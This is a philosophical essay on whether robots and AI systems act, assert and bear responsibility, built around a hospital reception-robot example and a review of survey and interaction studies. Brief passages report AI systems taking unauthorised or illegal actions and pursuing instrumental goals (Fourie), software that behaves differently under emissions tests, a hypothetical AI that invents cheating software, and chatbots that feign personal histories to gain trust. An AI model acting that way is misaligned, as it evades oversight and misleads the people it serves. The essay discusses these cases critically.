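Half of the question has a clear answer in the case of the language-model robot. The visitor can treat the directions as the hospital's without a theory of the model's mind, though what the hospital owes her if they are wrong is a separate matter. Whether the machine also answered is no clearer than whether it is an agent. The answer depends on whether the model has intentions, whether it has anything to lose and whether a speech act can be partial, and philosophers disagree about all three.

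Whether the errand robot asserts anything is, surprisingly, harder to settle than some questions about its agency. On Frankfurt's account, it clearly acts when it steers around a trolley, but being able to move doesn't help it assert anything. Checking the opening hours gives its answer better grounds, which is useful to the visitor, but a thermometer's reading can also have excellent grounds without being an assertion.

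Suppose the robot tells her, "I've checked, and it's open until six." Nobody at the hospital checked, and perhaps nobody there knows when the pharmacy closes today. We can still treat the hospital as the speaker if we take the sentence to mean that its robot has looked up the hours. The hospital then remains responsible for the answer, but it is reporting something that only the robot did. If the robot then silently leads her to the pharmacy door, it has shown her the way, which it can do even if it cannot tell anyone anything.

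## How do people judge whether a robot is acting?

Without needing a theory of agency, a visitor who follows the errand robot to the pharmacy treats it as taking her there, rather than just rolling the same way. Researchers have studied such judgments with surveys, experiments and video recordings. If the way people ordinarily talk about acting helps determine what counts as acting, researchers could learn from these results about the concept as well as the people who use it.

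### What surveys mean by "agency"

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people about the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and an expressive MIT robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which of the two is more able to feel pain.

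Gray and colleagues then looked for mental capacities that ranked the characters in similar ways, and found that the 18 capacities fell into two groups. They called the first group *experience*. It had eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. They called the second *agency*, and it had seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 per cent. God scored high on agency and low on experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kismet came between the chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency but was about level with the dead woman on experience.

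Agency and experience were also linked to different moral judgments. When survey respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, they tended to pick the one with more agency. The correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.22 for experience. Their judgments of which character would be more painful to harm correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

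In this research, "agency" is a label for a group of survey answers, not a theory of action. The 18 capacities in the survey did not include starting or guiding one's own movements. A security camera that remembered faces and recognised emotions would have two of the seven agency capacities, even if it never did anything. Frankfurt's spider, which guides its own legs across the table, would presumably score low on agency.

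### How many dimensions do people use?

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the 2007 survey shows how people compare characters, not how they think mental capacities fit together. If we ranked countries by their number of cars and then by their number of dentists, the two lists would probably look alike, but few people think driving and dentistry are related. Similarly, people who rank characters by joy may produce much the same list as people who rank them by pain, even if nobody thinks joy and pain belong together.

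Weisman and colleagues first had 405 people each rate either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, then repeated the study with 406 people. In a third study, 200 people rated both, and in a fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 things, from an adult human to a stapler. In all four studies, the capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers called body, heart and mind.

The abilities that had made up agency no longer formed a single group. Self-restraint and telling right from wrong were now grouped with pride and guilt, under heart, while the mind group included remembering, communicating and working toward a goal, along with seeing and hearing. Having intentions was about equally related to all three groups. But when Weisman and colleagues used the 2007 method, they got experience and agency again, so the number of dimensions seems to depend partly on the question people are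 asked.

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three groups in most of his data. His five samples ranged from 99 to 463 people, and the characters they judged included a home care robot and "the most advanced robot in 2050". He called the groups affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. Planning fell under moral and mental regulation, while communication fell under reality interaction, along with perceiving, learning and acting. Malle suggests that these two groups give "agency" two more specific meanings. The errand robot does quite well at reality interaction, since it sees people, talks to them and drives around. People could agree about that and still disagree about whether it has any moral or mental regulation.

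In one condition, Malle asked 159 people which capacities they would *want* a home or military robot to have, and the capacities fell into five groups. Two of these groups concern feelings, which none of Dung's five dimensions do, so the result doesn't support Dung's dimensions.

Surveys can also reveal groups only among the capacities they cover. Malle found his third group after he added questions about perception, thought and morality. So these studies support the general idea that people credit minds with several abilities that can vary separately, but they don't show which abilities make something an agent.

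### How people rate real AI systems

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States about 26 things, 14 of them AI systems. Each person rated half of the 26 after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The agency score came from two questions, one on how far the thing can make plans and work towards goals, and one on how far it can exercise self-control. Answers ran from 0 to 100.

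Every AI system scored above inanimate objects. The highest was Cicero, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. It scored about the same as the lowest-rated animal. Ladak and colleagues say in their introduction that this animal was a chicken, but they mention ants in their abstract. People rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

The order changed when the questions were about right and wrong. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest of the AI systems, about the same as a chimpanzee but lower than a corporation or an adult human. Cicero, which led on planning and self-control, scored relatively low. One of the two questions asked how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, so the scores may partly reflect how serious the harm could be rather than what people think of each system's abilities. A car can kill someone, while a Diplomacy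 program can only betray them in a game.

Kismet ranked above a chimpanzee in a 2007 survey, while Cicero only reached the level of a chicken in a 2025 survey. We can't conclude from this that people have become less impressed by machines, because the surveys involved different machines and questions, and one used comparisons while the other used a scale. Ladak and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which all eight machines, including Sophia, scored lower on agency than a frog.

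Jacobs and colleagues later found that people gave ChatGPT higher scores for both agency and experience after seeing it respond to three short prompts. The ratings evidently depend on what people have seen. If people saw only a photograph and a neutral description of our reception robot, they would probably give the recorded, operated and language-model versions the same score, because all three look the same.

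### What children look for

Studies of children give more evidence about which features make people see something as an agent. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) reviews many of them. In one, nine-month-old infants repeatedly watched a shape jump over a barrier to reach the other side. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer if the shape still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that they expected it to take the most efficient route to its goal. They were treating the shape roughly as someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would, long before they could have had any views about its beliefs.

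Children also pay attention to whether a robot moves by itself and responds to what happens around it. Infants of 18 months were more likely to follow a robot's gaze after seeing it respond to other people. In another study, children aged five and seven saw a robot dog that moved either autonomously or by remote control. They credited the autonomous dog with more feelings and thought it deserved more moral concern. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the contrast between the errand robot and the operated robot, and it suggests that even young children care about who is in control.

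In 2021 Flanagan and colleagues asked children aged five to seven and adults to predict what a robot or a human child would do. The robot always played science games because of its programming, and the human child always played them because he liked them. If the science game was broken, children expected the robot to play something else, but adults didn't. The experimenters then described a playmate who cried whenever she played science games. Adults expected the human child, but not the robot, to take this into account. The children were evenly split on what the robot would do.

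The adults seem to have assumed that a program is a fixed list of movements, which is reasonable for the recorded robot. But the errand robot checks whether the pharmacy is open, so it can change its plan while still following its program. In this respect, the children's expectation would be more accurate.

### Robovie and the idea of a new category

The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues asked children and teenagers about a robot called Robovie. Most said that it had feelings and that someone could sell it, and many wouldn't say whether it was alive. The researchers have suggested that people put such robots in a new category, between living things and objects.

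Children describe robots as having a combination of traits that neither animals nor ordinary machines have. In the studies that Flanagan and Kushnir review, children between four and fifteen say that robots can think and be upset, but from about the age of seven they deny that robots can be hungry or feel pain. The combination of having feelings and being for sale is weaker evidence, since both are true of a puppy in a pet shop.

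However, children's views of robots change with age. Many children between three and six think that robots get hungry and feel pain. Children of four to six think harming a robot is almost as wrong as harming a living thing, whereas older children see a clear difference. So if there is a new category, children don't start with it. Flanagan and Kushnir describe the change as a shift towards treating robots more like inanimate objects.

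Refusing to say whether Robovie is alive is also weak evidence for a third category. People who refuse may think Robovie is a borderline case, like a turquoise scarf that someone won't call blue or green. Ladak and colleagues found that people placed all 14 AI systems above a rock and below an ant on questions about whether it would be wrong to mistreat them, but this doesn't show that people put AI systems in a separate category.

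One way to test for a category is to see what people infer from it. If we tell someone that one dog has a certain organ, they will expect other dogs to have it. Kahn's suggestion would be much stronger if people who learned something surprising about Robovie expected it to be true of other robots but not of puppies or toasters. Without such evidence, we can explain most of the answers by saying that people credit robots with some abilities of living things and not others, as we would also expect from a profile of separate abilities.

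### One minute with a toy robot

Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022), in *When a Robot Comes to Life*, looked at what people do when a robot is in the room, rather than asking them to state their judgments as surveys do. They lent a palm-sized toy robot called Cozmo to six families in Sweden and analysed one minute of video in detail. In the video, a teenager called Oskar shows the robot to his sister Selma and her boyfriend Niklas. Cozmo can recognise faces and say names but can't understand speech, and Oskar controls some of its activities with a phone.

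Pelikan and colleagues use conversation analysis, which studies interactions step by step and interprets each move by how the next person responds. If you close one eye and I smile back, I have treated it as a wink, whereas if I offer you a tissue, I have treated it as a twitch. You can then correct me. The analyst doesn't need to guess what either of us was thinking.

They apply the same method to Cozmo. The robot's standing changes when someone's next action treats it differently. They find five forms of agency or non-agency within the minute.

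| Form | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous" agency | Cozmo rolled towards Niklas and said his name | Niklas looked up from the phone and greeted it |
| Hybrid agency | Oskar entered a name for Selma, and Cozmo said a garbled version of it | Selma looked at the phone, her brother and the robot, and laughed with him |
| Ascribed agency | Selma offered Cozmo a fist bump, and it did nothing | Oskar explained that it didn't want to, and Selma protested that she did |
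| Potential agency | Cozmo sat in front of Niklas | Niklas covered and uncovered its "eyes" to see whether it would react |
| Non-agency | Niklas went on testing it | Selma pointed out its little camera |

Cozmo was an "autonomous" agent only very briefly. Just before the greeting, Niklas was looking at the phone and calling the robot "it", and right afterwards he went back to the phone.

The analysis shows convincingly that people can change how they treat a robot within seconds. Because it covers one family for one minute, it can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about Cozmo. Pelikan and colleagues say the family needn't have believed the robot was like a living being. They compare the family's willingness to play along to the suspension of disbelief in a theatre, and to Clark and Fischer's idea that people treat robots as depictions.

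They also conclude that agency exists only in interaction with others and isn't a fixed property of an individual, so a robot's movements become actions only when other people recognise them as relevant. On this view, the errand robot isn't acting when it steers around a trolley in an empty corridor at night. But a person who shouts for help in an empty building wouldn't be acting either, at least until someone heard her, and that can't be right in the ordinary sense of "acting".

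Their account works better as a description of *being treated* as an agent, but it would then put the operated robot in the wrong group. Selma knew her brother was behind the prank, so she treated the robot and Oskar as acting together. A visitor who doesn't know about the employee in the back room would respond to the operated robot much as Niklas responded to the greeting, and analysing her response wouldn't reveal her mistake.

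### Actions that affect someone's "face"

Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that robotics researchers often call robots "social agents" without saying what this means. To fit most of this usage, they define a social agent as an agent that can perform social actions, and a social action as one that threatens or affirms someone's *face*.

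Face is a person's public self-image. It has a positive side, which is the wish for others to approve of us, and a negative side, which is the wish to be free to do as we like. Criticism threatens positive face and a request threatens negative face. The idea comes from the study of politeness, where Brown and Levinson proposed a formula for how heavily a threatening act weighs:

W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes on the hearer. Jackson and Williams accept that nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula helps explain why asking a stranger to move her car takes more tact than asking a friend to pass the salt.

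Almost anything the reception robot says will affect a visitor's face. When it answers her question, it affirms her face by granting her request. The directions also impose on her very slightly, because they imply that she should follow them. If the robot added that there was a large sign behind her, it would threaten her positive face by making her look unobservant. The errand robot can affect people's face more, since it takes up their time by approaching them and may have to ask them to move out of its way.

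For the "agent" part of the definition, Jackson and Williams adopt Floridi and Sanders's three conditions and their levels of abstraction. Current robots can count as agents for a typical user, who sees only their behaviour, but not for a developer, who knows that the robots' learning follows fixed rules. Jackson and Williams add a level in between for people who know roughly what controls the robot, including any human operator, but not how its parts work.

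The recorded robot isn't a social agent even for a visitor, because it only responds. Jackson and Williams would call it a *social actor*, which can affect someone's face but lacks autonomy or adaptability. The language-model robot seems to be a social actor too, because it also does nothing until someone speaks. The errand robot is a social agent for a visitor if it speaks more slowly when she asks it to, because it starts conversations and she can see it adapt.

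The operated robot also qualifies, as long as the employee sometimes speaks first. SnackBot, one of Jackson and Williams's main examples, is very similar. It delivered snacks and steered itself, but a person chose its destinations and selected its lines from prepared scripts. Jackson and Williams count it as a social agent for the people who ordered snacks but not for its developers. They also note that a hidden operator can make a robot more likely to qualify from the user's point of view. Someone who knew about the operator could not count the robot itself as an agent, but could still count a robot that does its own computing as one.

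The theory explains why visitors and engineers describe the same machine differently, and unlike Pelikan and colleagues' account, it requires the robot to have certain features. Its weakness is that it leaves out goals, which Jackson and Williams exclude because users can't observe them. Someone who sees a robot pull on a door handle can't tell whether its goal is to get in or it is just programmed to pull handles. Jackson and Williams admit that users have to make some inferences, such as whether a robot's movement was a response to something, but they think inferring a goal is a bigger step. Yet infants appear to infer goals at nine months, and a theory based on what users can observe should probably include something people see so readily.

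### A month with a chatbot

In most of these studies, people know little about how the machine works. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied what happens when people find out. They built a chatbot called Day using existing language models, and 22 adults in several countries talked to it for about a month. The participants knew that Day was an AI system, but they didn't know that it had instructions either to pursue topics in depth or to get "bored" and change the subject, or that it wrote a psychological profile of each of them and set goals for every conversation.

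Half of the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Twelve acted on its suggestions, including one who went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it. At the end of the study, the researchers interviewed the participants and showed them Day's instructions, profiles and goals.

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently after this. One now thought of Day as the "mastermind". Another said it made no difference, because nobody has to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Eleven looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. For instance, one participant had thought Day noticed her reluctance to go deeper, but the version she talked to never went deeper with anyone. Even so, participants continued to say that Day "wanted" or "decided" things.

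Yun and colleagues conclude that people and chatbots create agency together, turn by turn. They sort what participants described into intention, execution, adaptation and limit-setting, each of which can belong to the person, the chatbot or both. This scheme helps describe who was leading a conversation, but it is less useful for deciding whether Day was an agent, because it is built on the assumption that a chatbot can have agency.

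The participants who felt that Day had an agenda were right, since the researchers could easily show them a list of its goals. Dennett disagrees with Formosa and colleagues about whether the agenda was Day's *own*. Reading the instructions doesn't settle that, although it did answer the question about learning.

The study shows that people can still use words like "wanted" and "decided" after an explanation of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that they mean them literally. People also say that a printer "refuses" to print. The sample was small and mostly young, and the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and asked the questions themselves.

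### Do everyday judgments settle who is an agent?

Some philosophers would say that these judgments matter a great deal, because how people apply a concept partly determines its content. If children and adults everywhere called something an action and a theory implied that it wasn't, we would suspect that the theory was about a different concept. Pelikan and colleagues go further and hold that the way people treat a robot makes it an agent.

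Others give everyday judgments much less authority. Symons and Abumusab deny that users' opinions could settle whether a chatbot is an agent, and Dung thinks the patterns that make something goal-directed exist whether or not anyone notices them. The evidence supports their caution. Cozmo's standing changed several times in a minute, although its design stayed the same. Its sound designer told Pelikan that the team had built in mistakes on purpose, so that real failures would seem like part of the robot's charming character. Oskar's remark that Cozmo didn't want a fist bump may be the reaction the designers hoped for.

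Even if we doubt people's verdicts, we can learn from the standards they use. We usually judge that someone is asleep from their closed eyes and slow breathing, but these are only signs of sleep, so we change our minds if the person answers a question. People's judgments about robots similarly depend on more than how things look. Children saw the robot dog differently depending on whether someone was steering it, and some of Day's users withdrew the claim that it had learned from them.

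The standards people applied in these studies include moving without outside control, responding to what happens and taking sensible routes to a goal. They are much closer to Frankfurt's and Dennett's accounts than to Davidson's, since nobody required the robot dog to have reasons it could state. This counts against using a theory of fully intentional action as an analysis of our ordinary idea of acting.

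Everyday judgments are also too coarse for many practical decisions, even though people distinguish more than degrees of "mind". They separate planning from feeling, and the ratings of Cicero and the Tesla suggest that they separate planning from responsibility too. But a hospital can't use an average rating for "makes plans and works towards goals" to predict whether its errand robot will notice that the pharmacy has closed, so it would have to test the robot.

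A better experiment on the concept of agency would use a robot at the reception desk. Researchers could let people ask it for directions, show each person that the reply came from a stored sentence, a hidden employee or a language model, and then ask whether the robot had told them the way. Everyone would have heard the same words from the same machine, so any difference in their answers would have to come from what they learned about how the robot worked.

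## What follows for judging interactions with robots?

A woman comes to the hospital late one afternoon to collect urgent medicine for her father, who is ill at home. The robot at reception sends her to the second floor, but the pharmacy moved to the ground floor last week. By the time she finds the pharmacy, it has closed. Her father doesn't start the medicine until the next morning. He gets worse overnight and has to spend a week in hospital.

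People will want to know who is responsible, whether she should have relied on the robot, and perhaps whether it would be wrong of her to kick it. One proposal is to answer each question by looking at the abilities it depends on, without first deciding whether the robot is an agent. The case tests this proposal well because all four robots can make the same mistake.

The four robots would make the same mistake for different reasons. In the recorded version, nobody replaced the stored sentence after the move. In the operated version, the employee forgot about the move. The language-model robot had the new floor plan, but the model gave the old answer. The errand robot also had the new plan and checked the opening hours, but then followed a route saved in its memory and led the woman to a locked storeroom.

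### The responsibility gap

It is fairly easy to say who was at fault in the first two versions. Someone should have replaced the recording, and the employee should have remembered the move, unless the hospital never told her about it. With the other two robots, some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, explains their argument for a *responsibility gap*, which runs roughly like this:

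1. Only a moral agent can be responsible for harm, and the robot isn't one.
2. A person is responsible for harm only if she could foresee it and had some control over it.
3. Because the robot acts on its own, nobody could foresee or control what it would do.
4. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody should be.

Most philosophers who write about the gap accept that current machines aren't moral agents. Semler (2025) defends this view in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that existing AI systems can't act intentionally because they have no mental states, and that they have very little of the moral competence a moral agent needs.

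Semler also distinguishes beings whose actions can be morally wrong from beings we can hold responsible for what they do. A young child who hits her brother, for example, might do wrong without being fully responsible. If a machine were like this, it could do wrong and leave nobody to blame. But Semler thinks existing AI systems are far from meeting either standard, so the errand robot wouldn't create a gap in responsibility in this way.

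The premise about foresight and control is more doubtful. The hospital couldn't predict this particular mistake, but it could easily predict that the robot would sometimes give wrong directions. Several philosophers therefore think people remain responsible, though they disagree about why.

### Robots under supervision

In a 2018 paper that Köhler discusses at length, Sven Nyholm argues that today's automated systems have *supervised agency*. Such a system pursues a goal, uses representations and follows rules, but only in a limited area and under the supervision of someone who can stop it or take over. Nyholm concludes that the system and its supervisors act together, so we should assign responsibility as we do when people act together.

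He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult would step in if necessary. Similarly, a passenger who supervises a self-driving car and is ready to take over is responsible even though the car drives. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the manufacturer prefers, the manufacturer is responsible.

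To find the responsible people, Nyholm asks who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. For the errand robot, these questions have different answers. The receptionists can stop it, the hospital's managers decided what it should do, and the company that made it understands its memory. The woman was closest to the robot when it went wrong, but she had no authority over it and didn't know where the pharmacy was.

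This account makes supervision decisive, which is a problem when nobody supervises the robot. Suppose nobody watches the hospital's robot after five o'clock. It is odd to say the robot then acts under supervision, but the hospital seems more to blame, not less, for leaving it alone with visitors. Nyholm could reply that the hospital still had the authority to supervise the robot and is responsible for not using it.

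Köhler accepts that these systems have supervised agency but denies that they act together with anyone. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side aren't taking a walk together, because they don't have a shared intention. Köhler thinks Nyholm's best hope is Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, which has three requirements:

- Each partner intends that they do the thing together.
- Each intends to do it because of both partners' intentions, and through plans that fit together.
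- Both know all this.

A passenger may intend only to use the car to get home, while the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that they drive home together. The hospital could likewise use the errand robot to guide visitors without sharing any intention with it. Partners in a hierarchy need a shared intention too, so adding that one partner gives the orders doesn't solve the problem. Other accounts of shared intention are even less promising for Nyholm, since Margaret Gilbert's requires the partners to have obligations to each other and John Searle's treats shared intention as a basic biological phenomenon.

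This is a good objection to calling the arrangement a collaboration, but it gives us little reason to drop Nyholm's questions. As Köhler points out, we would ask the same questions if any other instrument had gone wrong.

### Using a robot as an instrument

Köhler thinks the hospital is responsible for the robot the way people are responsible for the instruments they use, including living ones such as police dogs. Someone who trains and sells police dogs has to prepare them properly for the job, make sure handlers can control them and warn buyers about the risks. The handler has to protect bystanders and avoid using a dog where the danger is too great.

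By the same reasoning, the robot's maker should have tested what happens when a department moves and warned the hospital that the robot may keep old routes in its memory. The hospital should have tested the robot after the move. Köhler would hold the maker and the hospital to stricter standards than dog trainers and handlers, because people have more control over an AI system than over an animal.

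On this account, whether a robot is an agent makes no moral difference in itself. Suppose a dog and a machine with a random element each have a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander. Köhler sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine, although only the dog is an agent. The moral judgement depends on how likely and serious the harm is, how much control people have, and how much care they take.

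Köhler can therefore answer the argument for a responsibility gap. People can choose which jobs to give a system even if nobody can predict how it will do them. An unpredictable chess program is harmless, but it would be reckless to send an armed robot into battle if nobody could predict what it would do. A reliable system can also fail now and then. If the risk was low enough and everyone took reasonable care, he would call the failure an accident. Nobody would be responsible for it, but there would be no gap, because nobody should be held responsible in such a case.

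This may seem too convenient. We can blame a human receptionist who forgets about the move. If the hospital replaces her with a robot that makes the same mistake as often, there may be nobody to blame, even though just as many visitors end up on the wrong floor.

But the hospital makes one decision that affects thousands of visitors, so we can expect more care from it than from a tired receptionist. If 200 people a day ask the robot for directions and it misdirects one in a thousand, about 73 people a year will go to the wrong place. The hospital couldn't know that this woman would be one of them, but it could estimate the total and decide whether it was acceptable.

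### Designer, user and artefact

In 2015 US regulators discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software reduced emissions during a test and let them rise on the road to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) point out in *AI, agency and responsibility* that the software was essential to the fraud, but they know of nobody who blamed the software.

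They explain the case with what they call *triadic agency*. A user gives a designer the task of achieving a goal, the designer creates an artefact for that purpose, and the artefact helps to bring about the result. At Volkswagen, the managers were the users, the engineers were the designers and the software was the artefact. Here, "user" means whoever commissions the artefact, so at our reception desk the user is the hospital, not the woman who asked for directions.

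All three contribute to the agency that produces the result, but an artefact contributes only as a cause. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that only people have intentions and only people are responsible. So however well the robot finds its way around, its lack of intentions is decisive.

The errand robot's saved route is a harder case, because nobody wrote it. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a similar case in which Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an AI system that invents the cheating software by itself. Investigators would then have to ask what the people who ordered and built the system had thought about the possibility of an illegal solution. At the hospital, they could ask who decided that the robot should save routes, and why nobody checked them. On this view, a result can always be traced back to some people's decisions, though more capable machines make this harder.

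The claim that artefacts can't have intentions is controversial, and Johnson and Verdicchio admit that they have no decisive evidence that computers couldn't have mental states. But they also have a practical reason for holding people responsible, since doing so motivates people to behave well. A robot might also improve after complaints, but that is a reason to correct it, which engineers can do without blaming it. If everyone blamed only the robot, the hospital would have less reason to be careful.

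Even if people remain responsible for what robots do, there may be decisions they shouldn't hand over. Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even accurate ones, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. Suppose two visitors approach the errand robot together and one is short of breath. Semler's argument suggests that the robot shouldn't decide whom to help first. However, if the hospital has told it to always help the sicker person first, the staff have arguably already made the moral decision. The argument is stronger if the robot has to work out for itself what would be fair.

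### Could the robot be liable in law?

These accounts are mainly about moral responsibility, but a court could also order the hospital to pay compensation. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency. Moral agency depends on inner motivation, especially intention. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. It differs from *legal personhood*, the status of being able to have rights and duties. A newborn baby and a company are both legal persons, but only the company can sign a contract, and it can do so whether or not it is a moral agent.

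Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. The legal agency of companies is conventional. He considers both legal and moral agency controversial for individual non-humans, but thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent. Legislators could therefore make the errand robot a legal agent without deciding whether it has a mind.

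They might want to do this if existing law left nobody responsible for some harms. Fourie is concerned about AI systems that develop *instrumental goals*, which are goals nobody gave them that help them achieve their other goals. He cites security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions. According to Fourie, nobody has attributed these actions to a particular company or developer. He concludes that human and corporate agency won't be enough to deal with every case.

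The incidents don't establish this. A company may have been responsible even though nobody has attributed an action to it, and on Köhler's view we would first have to ask how much care it took. Making the errand robot a legal agent also wouldn't do much for the woman's father, because the robot, unlike a company, owns nothing it could use to pay damages. Legislators could make the hospital buy insurance for the robot, but then the hospital would be paying anyway.

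A judge has to decide whether the hospital owes the father money, and finding that the robot has "a minimal level of autonomy" doesn't settle that. But legislators can set a cutoff, as many countries do when they treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday. A statute could define an "autonomous robot" as a machine that moves among the public without anyone steering it, and make its owner pay for any harm it causes. The court could then apply the rule without a theory of agency.

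Legislators would still need to choose the right dimension. This statute would cover the errand robot but not the language-model robot, which can send people to the wrong floor just as easily. The harm came from the directions, so a rule about machines that give the public safety-related information would fit the case better. It could even cover the recorded robot, which has no agency on Dung's account. A rule that made the robot liable instead of the hospital would be worse, since it could help companies avoid blame, as Timaite and Castelle fear.

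### Should she have relied on the answer?

Whether the woman should have relied on the directions depends little on whether the robot is an agent. The employee behind the operated robot is plainly an agent, but she forgot that the pharmacy had moved. If someone had updated the recording, the recorded robot would have been right every time. People also rely on hospital signs, which have no agency.

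It is more useful to know how accurate the robot is and whether anyone is accountable for its mistakes. Visitors usually can't check its accuracy themselves. If the hospital is accountable for wrong directions, it has a reason to make sure the robot gives correct ones, and visitors have someone to complain to. The hospital can take responsibility for what the robot says even if the robot doesn't assert anything in its own right.

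Some abilities in an agency profile do affect accuracy. A robot that can update its information when it gets new evidence may discover that a department has moved. But memory can also preserve a mistake, as it did with the errand robot. The hospital therefore needs to know how well the robot gives directions after a department moves, which a general rating of the robot's agency can't show.

A friendly manner is poor evidence of accuracy. Symons and Abumusab say that most developers want people to trust their chatbots, and that some chatbots talk as if they had bodies or personal histories. They note that DeepMind built its chatbot Sparrow to avoid this deception. The language-model robot can't leave the desk, but if it said, "I was up there myself this morning," the woman might feel more confident.

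We sometimes want more than accuracy from someone we trust. If a friend had sent the woman upstairs without bothering to check, she might feel betrayed as well as inconvenienced. This kind of trust seems to require an agent, and probably one that can care about her or make a commitment. Trusting the recorded robot in this way would be a mistake, and trusting the other machines this way may be one too. But she didn't need this kind of trust to find the pharmacy, and if she feels betrayed, she can hold the hospital responsible.

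### Harm to relationships and norms

A robot could also do harm while giving accurate directions. Symons and Abumusab argue that machines can damage relationships, social norms and institutions without being moral agents or having the abilities of an adult human. They give the example of CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which she marketed as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. Even if every customer understood the service, agreed to it and enjoyed it, widespread use of such services might change what customers expect from human partners, which would affect people who had never used a chatbot.

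They also ask whether care robots will change people's sense of responsibility for elderly relatives. Similarly, staff at the hospital who used to stop and help lost visitors might start to assume that the robot would do it. Visitors who couldn't make themselves understood to the robot would then be worse off than before it arrived.

Symons and Abumusab think the effects depend partly on how much agency a machine has and what kind. Being able to hold a conversation surely matters, because it lets a machine take the place of a companion or colleague. But even the recorded robot could give staff an excuse to walk past a lost visitor, so the effects may depend as much on what a machine replaces as on its abilities.

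There is still little evidence for these harms. CarynAI had about 1,000 customers in May 2023, which shows demand for the service but not that it harmed anyone's relationships. Some changes may also be welcome. Symons and Abumusab discuss an AI system that could attend business meetings on someone's behalf, and admit that few people might miss the old kind of meeting.

### Can anyone wrong a robot?

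Suppose the woman kicks the errand robot, and the hospital then erases its memory to remove the old route. The kick may damage the hospital's property, but neither she nor the hospital has wronged the robot unless it is a moral patient, meaning that it matters for its own sake.

According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences such as joy and pain. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough to make something a moral patient, but there is less agreement that it is necessary. Several have recently expressed sympathy for the idea that some form of agency would be enough, even without consciousness. We can set out one version of the argument like this:

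1. A being is a moral patient if it has interests that matter to it.
2. If a being can reflect on its interests and endorse them, it cares about them, so they matter to it.
3. A being could do this without having any experiences.
4. So a being without any experiences could be a moral patient.

Dung considers which of his dimensions of agency could support such a conclusion. Without minimal goal-directedness, a being would have no interests based on agency. But having a goal isn't enough, since a chess program has one and we don't wrong it by beating it. A being that can plan also has interests in the more distant future, which might make killing it worse because death would frustrate its long-term goals. But the fact that a goal is long-term doesn't show that it matters morally.

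The best candidate is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, which belongs to the highest level of intentionality. Dung takes this suggestion from the philosopher Jonathan Birch without committing to it, and has defended the moral importance of sentience elsewhere.

If the suggestion is right, having more agency overall doesn't necessarily give a robot a stronger moral claim. The errand robot has more autonomy and efficacy than the language-model robot. These help it reach the pharmacy, but they don't help it reflect on its interests, and they have no bearing on whether anyone can wrong it.

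Philosophers who require sentience can reply that the second premise uses "care" too loosely. A program could compare its goals, check them for conflicts and mark some as approved. But if it feels nothing, it is hard to see why frustrating those goals would be bad *for the program*. Opponents of the sentience requirement can imagine a novelist who has lost all capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still wants to finish her book. Burning the manuscript would surely wrong her, which suggests that sentience isn't necessary. However, the novelist is still conscious, so the example doesn't show that we could wrong a being with no experiences at all.

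To apply either view to the two robots with language models, we would need to know whether they can reflect on their goals or feel anything. Asking them won't help much. A robot may say that it loves helping visitors because its model was trained on human writing, in which people often say such things about their work. If a robot reconsidered a goal and then behaved differently as a result, that would be better evidence of reflection, though not of feeling.

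A moral agent also needn't be a moral patient. Semler argues that consciousness isn't necessary for moral agency, so an unconscious machine could in principle be responsible for wrongdoing. If being a moral patient requires sentience, nobody could wrong that machine. Semler thinks such a machine could be a full moral agent and still be unfit for some roles in the moral community because it isn't conscious.

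### Is behaviour enough?

The philosopher John Danaher defends *ethical behaviourism*, roughly the view that if a robot consistently behaves like a being we already accept as a moral patient, we have enough reason to treat the robot as one too. The view is attractive because we can't observe anyone else's pain directly, so we judge whether a dog is suffering, for example, largely by what it does.

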